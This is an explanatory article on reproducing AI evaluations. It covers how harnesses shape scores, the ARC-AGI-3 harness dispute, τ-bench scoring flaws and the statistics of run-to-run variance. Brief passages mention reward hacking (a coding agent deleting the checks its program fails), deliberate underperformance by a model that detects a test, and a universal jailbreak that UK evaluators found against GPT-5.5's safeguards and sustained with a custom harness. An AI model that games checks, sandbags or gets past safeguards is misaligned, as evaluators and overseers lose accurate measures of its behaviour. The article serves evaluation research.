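# Reproducing AI evaluations: tests run by developers, outside auditors and user communities

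## What an AI evaluation is, what it means to reproduce one, and who runs them

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an artificial intelligence system does, with a rule for scoring the result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let different teams compare systems. Developers run evaluations while they build a system and publish some of the scores when they release it. Buyers use those scores to choose products. Regulators have also begun to use evaluations. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*.

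In early evaluations of language models, the programs behind chatbots, a tester entered a question, the model produced an answer, and a person or program marked it. Many current systems can also act as agents, which use tools to work towards a goal over several steps. They look things up, run code, change files or records, react to the result and try again. An agent's score depends on much besides the model, so two teams testing the same model can get different scores without either making a mistake.

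### One task, from prompt to score

τ-bench (the first character is the Greek letter tau) is a benchmark for customer service that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline, by the count in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). A typical airline customer wants to move to an earlier flight, an example that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

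The testers first set up an environment, meaning everything the agent can observe and change. Here it consists of a database of customers, flights and reservations, and a customer to talk to. A second language model plays the customer, working from written instructions that set out what the customer wants. The testers also give the agent policy rules on what it may and may not do for a passenger.

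A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The harness is the software that turns it into an agent. It assembles the prompt (the text that goes into the model), including the policy, the customer's message and a list of tools. The tools are functions. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists "get_user_details", "search_direct_flight" and "book_reservation" among those for the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. When the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs it on the database and feeds the result back to the model. When the reply is a message for the customer, the harness delivers it and feeds back the customer's answer. In the earlier-flight task, the agent might ask for a customer number, look up the reservation, check it against the policy, search for flights, offer one and, if the customer agrees, write the change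 into the database. This cycle repeats until the conversation ends or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

Small choices in the harness can decide whether a task succeeds. The code released with τ-bench offers four harnesses, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes how two of them treat a badly formatted tool request: one ends the task there and then, the other lets the model carry on. A tester therefore never scores a bare model on a task like this, only a system: the model together with its harness and settings. (Many papers write "scaffold" for the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the machinery that hands out tasks and adds up scores.)

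The next part of an evaluation is the scoring rule, which in τ-bench has two conditions. The database must end up identical to the state the task's author expected, and the agent's messages must contain any information the task requires, which a program checks by searching for the text. The agent gets no credit for courtesy or for saying that it succeeded. If it writes that it has booked a flight, the reservation must exist in the database. *The Double Measurement Confound* checked this by replaying the record of a successful attempt, which scored 1, and then the same record with one database entry altered, which scored 0.

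Tasks with many acceptable answers can't be checked as cleanly, so testers use human graders or a second model that marks against written criteria, which adds another source of variation. An attempt, called a "trial" in many papers, is one try at one task. A run is one complete pass through the set, for instance all 50 airline tasks. A model's output varies between attempts, so the same system can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

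### Capability, agency and how to measure them

Capability is what a system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do, which testers call propensity. Testers cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance. A poor performance may mean that the system cannot do the task, or that the testers did not give it a fair chance. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that a prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what the model could do with a better one. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

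In testing, agency means how far a system pursues a goal over many steps without help. This meaning is narrower than the one in philosophy and doesn't imply that the system has wishes or intentions. An assistant that answers each question about fares correctly but needs a person to tell it what to do next has capability but very little agency. The earlier-flight task requires somewhat more agency because the agent has to find facts the customer left out, follow the policy throughout, and change its plan if the first flight is full.

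The simplest measure is the share of tasks completed. An agent that completes 30 of the 50 airline tasks scores 60%. This score is easy to compute, but it's also easy to read too much into it. It depends on how hard the tasks are, and an agent that went straight to the answer gets the same credit as one that stumbled on it.

Counting actions separates finishing a task from finishing it efficiently. If a person finishes a task in 10 moves and an agent finishes it in 100, the agent is a tenth as efficient. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, bases its score on this kind of comparison (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It counts only moves that affect the game, not any reasoning the model does between them.

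An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using estimates where it lacks reliable times. The agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

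A two-hour time horizon means that the curve gives the agent an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. People often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, but when the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the expert. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks near the horizon of its GPT-5 agent, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, and this one is based mostly on software work. For operating a computer by sight, METR (2026) puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower.

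### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Suppose a company announces that its new agent completes 60% of the airline tasks. There are several ways to check that claim, and they test different things.

The company can repeat the test by having the same team run the same system on the same tasks. If the second run gives 58% and the third 62%, the score is fairly steady, but if the second gives 44%, the score first announced was partly luck.

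To reproduce the result, another team uses the company's setup. For example, a university group obtains the code, tasks and settings, runs them on its own machines and gets 58%. This rules out a slip or an undisclosed step in the company's laboratory. The two scores don't have to be identical. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society whose definitions much of computer science follows, asks in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) for agreement "with stated precision" over multiple trials, so the original team has to say how much variation it expects.

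To replicate it, a third group would test the same claim with its own setup. The claim would have to be broader than the score, for example that the new agent handles flight changes better than its predecessor. The group would write new airline tasks, build its own harness and compare the two agents. If the new agent did better again, that would be much stronger evidence than another 60% on the original tasks, because the finding would no longer depend on one harness and one set of questions. A different result would be harder to interpret, because the original claim may be false or may hold only under the conditions of the first test.

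*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and showed how much a ranking can depend on the harness. It used a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects the difference one wants to measure. The coefficient was above 0.93 on every benchmark for rankings of complete systems, each model fixed to its harness, but fell as low as 0.15 for rankings of the underlying models. A buyer choosing a complete system could therefore rely on the system rankings, but a reader who wanted to know which model is better would learn very little from some of these benchmarks.

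ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match other sciences, so older papers may use the words in the opposite sense. Definitions still differ slightly between fields. In social science, according to *REPRO-Bench* (2025), reproducing means getting consistent results from the original data and methods, and replicating means applying the same methods to new data. ACM, however, expects a replicating team to develop its materials independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines "repeatability" as a researcher's ability to repeat their own computation reliably.

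Recreating "the same setup" is also harder in AI than in most computing. The model often runs on a company's servers, and the company can change the model's configuration without changing its name. As a result, two teams can follow identical instructions but test different systems.

### When a reproducible result measures the wrong thing

One airline task in τ-bench concerns a customer who wants to cancel a flight and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket and, if it is non-refundable, refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database as it was, and this task requires no particular text in the reply. So an agent that does nothing at all passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such a do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. (*The Double Measurement Confound*,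 which checked the shop tasks more recently, counts 5 of 115.)

Any team that repeats the test will get exactly that 38%, whereas a working agent's score can vary between runs. But the figure is worthless as a measure of customer service, because it measures only the share of tasks in which the right outcome looks the same as doing nothing. A working agent's score of 46% on the airline tasks therefore shows less competence than it might suggest, since an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

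Reproducing an evaluation's results does not establish its construct validity or its external validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, trace this idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. A test has external validity if its results carry over to ordinary use. This is uncertain for τ-bench because language models play its customers, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for human customers. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accordingly asks for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as separate items.

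Other faults can persist however many times an evaluation is reproduced. Contamination means that test tasks or answers have reached the model, either in its training data or during the test, for example through a web search. Every team that tests the model on those tasks may then get the same inflated score. Reward hacking means scoring well through a loophole without doing the intended work, as when a coding agent deletes the checks its program fails. If the loophole isn't closed, the model can exploit it again when the next team runs the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also lists faults that lower scores, including refusals, unsolvable tasks and deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test. Some faults can be fixed once they are found. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that τ-Bench Verified, a later edition of τ-Bench, corrected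 dozens of invalid tasks.

Sometimes people disagree about the right answer to a test. Re-running the test can't settle this, so it matters who sets it. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer, but the scoring rule marked it as a failure. A passenger would probably call that a bad rule, though an airline that wants its policy kept might not.

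### Who runs evaluations

In first-party evaluation, developers test their own models to learn whether a new version is better than the last one, what it broke, and whether it is ready to release. Only they have access to unreleased versions and the training data, and only they can authoritatively report some facts, such as where the data came from. They also have a commercial interest in the results. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them independent, and found that the developers' reporting on social effects such as bias was sparse and often superficial.

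Third-party evaluation is evaluation by anyone other than the developer. Outside evaluators include university groups, research organisations like METR and government institutes. They usually test whether a claim about a model's abilities or dangers holds up without relying on the developer's word. Their independence is limited because they often need the developer to give them access to a model before its release or to records of its reasoning. Their methods are also new. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026, it said that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

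A user community is a group of people who share a setting where a system is used, such as Wikipedia editors, technicians in a factory or callers to a health helpline. They want to know whether the system works in that setting, on their material and by their standards. Strictly speaking, they are also third parties, but community evaluation differs from the usual outside test because the users help decide what to test and what counts as success. An institute would normally decide both before anyone uses the system.

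A user community differs from a large group of users in sharing a standard for what makes an answer good. On a public voting site, anonymous visitors put their own questions to two models and pick the answer they prefer. The total shows what a mixed group of strangers liked on the questions they happened to bring, without a common standard behind their choices. Wikipedia's editors, who do share a standard, can agree that a fluent paragraph with an invented reference is a failure, though a passing voter may well prefer it to a clumsy paragraph with a real one. They can also disagree, argue the case and rewrite the test. However, their verdict covers their own setting and may reflect its blind spots. Not everything labelled "community" comes from a community in this sense. The "community leaderboard" of ARC-AGI-3 is a public list to which anyone can submit scores, and its contributors may have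 nothing in common beyond an interest in the benchmark.

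## Deciding what a score should show and choosing the harness

The first step in any evaluation is to write down the claim the score should support. "This agent is good at airline customer service" is too vague to test. It could mean that the agent can do the work when skilled people set it up, that it does the work better than a rival's agent, or that no customer can talk it into giving a refund it should refuse. Each claim needs a different harness, and a tester who picks the harness first may get a score that supports none of them.

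### Three kinds of claim

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI sorts most evaluation claims into three groups: claims about capability, comparisons between systems, and claims about safeguards.

A capability claim concerns the best a system can plausibly do, so the tester should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together, including the tools, the harness and the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Even that setup often gives only a lower limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score shows what a model did with one harness and one budget, not the most the model can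 do. It also wants testers to report the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works one time in twenty is still serious if twenty attempts are cheap.

A controlled comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system. The tester either runs all the systems in one shared harness or picks a fixed set of harnesses in advance. METR measures time horizons this way, using one set of tasks, one method of fitting the curve and a few reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged its task set and moved its tests to different software, it retested models under the new setup so that a difference in scores would not simply reflect the change. However, a shared harness may lack a feature that one of the models depends on. A tester could in principle build the best possible harness for each system and task, but OpenAI considers that impractical for now.

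Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer puts around a model to prevent misuse. An evaluator testing them plays the attacker and should have whatever a real attacker would have, including a custom harness. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of text that got past the safeguards on all the harmful requests in the test. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern and kept it in place through long conversations. If they had just typed prompts by hand, they could have made only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting. However, giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget overstates the danger.

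OpenAI leaves open how to choose a harness for claims about propensity. A harness that keeps an agent working longer may also change which kinds of unwanted behaviour appear.

### How two harnesses treat the same model in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games became the best-documented case of a harness changing a score. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, launched it in March 2026. An agent receives each game screen as text, chooses an action and sees the new screen. It has to work out both the rules and the goal. What it learns on one move helps only if it remembers it on the next, so how the harness handles memory matters a great deal.

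ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. In the version that OpenAI examined in July 2026, the harness kept a record of past moves and the brief notes the model wrote beside them. After every move, it discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. If a model works out on its tenth move that touching a blue tile rotates the walls, it has that rule on the eleventh move only if it put it in its notes. Otherwise it has to work out the rule again, and later the record of the tenth move disappears as well.

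The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. With OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long and continues from the summary. Both features are settings in OpenAI's API, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. Outside teams such as ARC Prize can run this harness, but they can't read the private reasoning it carries forward.

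The benchmark also has two sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses the unpublished semi-private games for its official leaderboard and requires the companies whose models it tests not to store them. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but under the standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

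### What the change of harness did to the scores

OpenAI investigated the 7.8% score, which was puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe running GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies.

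OpenAI ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. ARC Prize then tested both harnesses on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, using the semi-private games, and also found a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the provider's harness, at a cost of $18,817.

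Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider's, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 points. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of about 80 points. Changing the effort setting could move Astra's score by 45 points with the standard harness, while every setting gave between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider's.

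The 96.7% came from the run with reasoning effort set to none. A model on that setting should have little private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other part of the adapter may account for much of the gain. ARC Prize's table does not separate the effects of the adapter's features. Each score also comes from a single run. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one score. However, the gap between the harnesses appears in all six rows.

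A budget based on ARC Prize's testing policy would have been too low for the Astra runs. The policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but the table of results shows that all twelve runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791.

### The argument over which score counts

OpenAI argues that the standard harness understated the model's ability. Its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. The harness removed that reasoning after every move, which would not normally happen in ChatGPT or Codex. Bigio and Sanders therefore recommend comparing models on tests that use the production settings.

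ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of the engineers who build software around it, and it had evidence that such software can make scores misleading. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained strategies for the known game that did not transfer. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to beat the games with only the standard harness and the notes it chooses to keep.

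According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every API user. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these criteria. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings, but he could accept that if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

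This distinction is sensible and excludes a harness with the answers built in, but it doesn't make two companies' memory features equal. Comparing two models, each in its own provider's harness, therefore still means comparing two systems. The standard harness can also be unfair, because an identical interface can hurt one model's performance more than another's. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had been calling OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it had, the July ranking was less neutral than ARC Prize intended.

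The standard harness also makes the comparison with people awkward. The human players who set the baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment before, so a harness that retains reasoning is closer to their situation. In the provider's harness, which retains reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Extra tools would favor the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

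In September ARC Prize decided to publish both scores and label each with its harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes them. That was the right outcome because OpenAI and ARC Prize were testing different claims. The standard score helps show how models compare when they must manage their own notes through one plain interface, while the provider's score helps show what a developer can get from a model by using the features that come with it.

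### What the harness did to the rankings

Problems arose when people compared scores from different harnesses. In late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the official test with 30.2%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. Days later, a headline reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. But Sol's 38.3% came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from ARC Prize's official test. Because the games and settings differed as well as the models, the two scores could not show which model was ahead.

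The same thing happened on a larger scale when GPT-6 Astra appeared. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the provider's harness and Sol the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol, but one of about 55 points instead of 92.

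By early December 2026, different models led in the two harnesses. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi quotes ARC Prize's November figures for OpenAI's newest models, which put GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in the provider's harness and 70.3% in the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds two competitors' scores from the foundation's 4 December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Source |
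|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 | thezvi |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 | thezvi |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

Ranking the models by their best published scores puts Astra first and Fable 5.2 last, but on the shared harness Fable 5.2 leads Astra by almost 11 points. The table doesn't show how Fable 5.2 would do with Anthropic's own memory features, so a buyer can't conclude that Astra makes the better complete system. There is reason to expect a large gain, since TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which the earlier Claude Opus 5 cleared every level.

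With the providers' harnesses, the three models that have scores are within 2.5 points of each other and close to the maximum, so the games are now too easy in that setup to separate them. With the standard harness, the same three are spread over about 20 points. The score also rises from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas with the provider's harness it had almost no room to rise (99.9% to 100%). The price with the provider's harness fell from $18,817 to about $4,100, and cost is more informative than the score once the score reaches its ceiling.

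### Coding and customer service

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case because its games depend heavily on memory, but changing the harness has also affected scores on more ordinary work, though by less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a program scores each attempt by running tests on the agent's code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that switching the harness changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A difference that large could easily reverse the order of two competing models.

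Scores on single questions with short answers are less sensitive to the test setup than scores on agent tasks, where the harness can affect each of many steps. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The interface used to reach a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's τ-bench score differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own API and the generic chat interface that many testers use for every model. MiniMax has an interest in that result, but the result points to the same problem as the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. Testers who use one interface for all models, to treat them equally, may disable a feature that one of them relies on to perform well.

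Epoch AI's advice largely matches OpenAI's. It considers a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models. To find out what the best current systems can do, testers need to use leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Epoch AI also warns against customising the harness for each model, because a tester who keeps adjusting it until the score rises may be fitting it to the benchmark.

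The evidence for customer service is much thinner. *The Double Measurement Confound* (September 2026) compared three models in all four of τ-bench's harnesses. One uses the model's built-in format for requesting tools, another adds worked examples, and the other two have the model write its action as plain text, either directly or after a line of reasoning. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models wrote their actions directly, but came last when they wrote a line of reasoning first.

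Each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks, however, with one attempt at each. A shift of 0.267 is therefore four tasks out of 15, and chance could produce a difference of that order. The researchers found no statistically significant effects and treat the figures as estimates only. The choice of harness accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for under 1%, with most of the rest down to the tasks themselves. This makes it plausible that the harness matters as much as the model on τ-bench, but it can't establish how much either matters. (How many harnesses a firmer answer would take is a statistical question for the next part.)

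### A rule for choosing, and signs of a bad fit

A workable rule is that testers should supply whatever the claim assumes and leave the system to do whatever it is claimed to do. If an airline wants to know how well a product will serve its passengers, the product's harness is assumed, so the test should use it unchanged. If a researcher claims that one model plans better than another, both models must do their own planning, in a harness that treats them alike and handicaps neither. If a developer claims that its safeguards can withstand experts, the testers need an expert's tools. Testers should choose the harness before the first scored run, because once they have seen the scores, they can too easily find reasons to prefer the harness that scored better.

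*The Double Measurement Confound* states part of this rule formally. Let D<sub>claimed</sub> be the decisions a benchmark is supposed to measure and D<sub>model</sub> the decisions the harness leaves to the model. A score supports a claim about the model only if D<sub>claimed</sub> ⊆ D<sub>model</sub>, meaning that the model makes every decision the claim credits to it.

The researchers reached this condition by examining ComtradeBench, a benchmark for collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. An agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. In the original version, the harness did all of this. Models from Moonshot and Anthropic both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, seven models submitted exactly the same data. When the researchers had the models do this work and checked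 the submissions against the correct records, four of the seven still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero.

If a plain script scores nearly as well as the best models, or if very different models tie exactly, the scores probably come from the harness rather than the models. Running such a script takes almost no time or compute, so it is a sensible first check on any harness that retries, sorts or submits for the model.

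A harness can also do too little. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that scored zero, had retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Its zero reflects trouble with writing the file and is little evidence of how it copes with an unreliable data service. The researchers dropped another task because it required 750 rows of output, more than a single submission could hold. Testers can find such cases by reading the logs of failed attempts. Signs that the harness caused the failure include a model repeatedly rediscovering the same fact, badly formatted requests and answers that break off at a length limit. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem with ARC-AGI-3 by looking at what GPT-5.6 Sol was doing between moves.

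Testers can also find problems by changing one condition and running the test again. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out can't support a claim about a system's limits. If the score collapses on a new task of the same kind, as Opus 4.6's did, the harness probably contains knowledge of the old task. If two reasonable harnesses rank the models differently, the result is about complete systems, not yet about the models themselves. The tester can then either change the harness to fit the claim or keep the harness and narrow the claim to the system tested.

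## How many runs, tasks and harnesses are enough

The same system will score differently from one run to the next, even in the same harness. Repeating the test makes the average steadier, but it can't show whether the result would hold on other tasks or in another harness. A tester with a limited budget therefore has to decide whether to spend it on more runs, more tasks or more harnesses.

### Why identical runs give different scores

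A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time.

Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the machine adds them. That order can change with the hardware, how the software splits the work among processors, and the other requests the server handles in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

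Agents magnify these differences, because everything an agent writes becomes part of the text it reads before its next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces an example from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems. Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programs could loop directly over a set of pages. In two attempts at temperature 0, it wrote the same first 93 tokens and then diverged at the 94th. In one attempt, it proposed searching for the relevant code, then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it proposed checking the Django source, then searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

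Repeated attempts at the same task still diverge at temperature 0, but later. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, two attempts typically first differed at the fifth token with the usual temperature and at the 56th with temperature 0. The agent's tools can also add variation, for instance through timing, as can errors by the company that hosts the model.

Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore a poor way to make an agent test reproducible. It did not make scores steadier from run to run in any of the six pairings of model and harness that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. It can also change what the test measures. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so a tester who chose 0 would have measured a system 11 points worse than the one people use.

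### How far the scores move

The same study gives the best available measure of this variation for coding agents. It tested three open models with two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in a harness called R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but a single run could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5. If a developer runs an old and a new version once each and finds a 2-point gain, the difference may be due to chance alone.

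These models are far weaker than today's best, and scores can vary less when a system solves nearly every task. Many products now summarise or cut the history of an attempt. Neither harness did this, so the study doesn't show whether it would make scores more or less steady.

A newer case is ARC-AGI-3, where the dispute over harnesses has drawn more attention than the variation between runs of the same harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write and revise their own harnesses for the puzzle games, and scored each version once on 20 games. They then tested one finished harness, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, nine more times unchanged. The ten scores averaged 48.5 and ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The original score, 53.6, was the second highest, so anyone who had seen only that run would have overrated the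 harness by about 5 points.

Much of the difference from SWE-bench Verified comes from the small number of games. On a single game, the median standard deviation was 18.8 points. If the games vary independently, averaging over 20 of them divides that by the square root of 20, which gives 4.2 points, close to what the researchers observed. They picked this harness after seeing the results, so it is one case and not a typical value. They also could not rule out unannounced changes by the model's provider between August and September. Large effects were still clear despite the noise. The first version of this harness scored 20.4, and all ten runs of the final version beat that by at least 23 points.

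### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Two agents can both score 60% on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks even if one solves the same 30 tasks in every run and the other solves each task in six runs out of ten. An airline could give the first agent the kinds of request it always handles, but it couldn't rely on the second for any kind of request.

Testers use three measures to tell such agents apart. The familiar one, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Many papers estimate it from one run, although several runs give a better estimate. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. If a tester makes m attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

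pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. The second formula gives the share that contain only successes. Suppose 6 of 10 attempts at a task succeed. The ten attempts form 45 pairs, of which 6 contain two failures and 15 contain two successes. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over all its tasks.

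Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, solves 34.4% of problems on an average try (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five tries (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real values are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. A tester therefore can't calculate pass^k by raising the average score to the kth power and has to run each task at least k times.

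The right measure depends on the consequences of a failure. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits attacks on a system's safeguards, where one success is enough. It also suits coding when a programmer has a good automatic check and can retry until the code works. An airline should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a passenger whose booking the agent cancels by mistake usually gets no second try.

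Models can be inconsistent even on questions they rarely get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. On a stricter measure that requires correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text questions.

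Those failure rates come from questions selected for inconsistency, so they don't apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The questions also need only a single answer and no harness. An agent that has to get dozens of steps right has many more chances to make a mistake, although it can sometimes notice and fix one.

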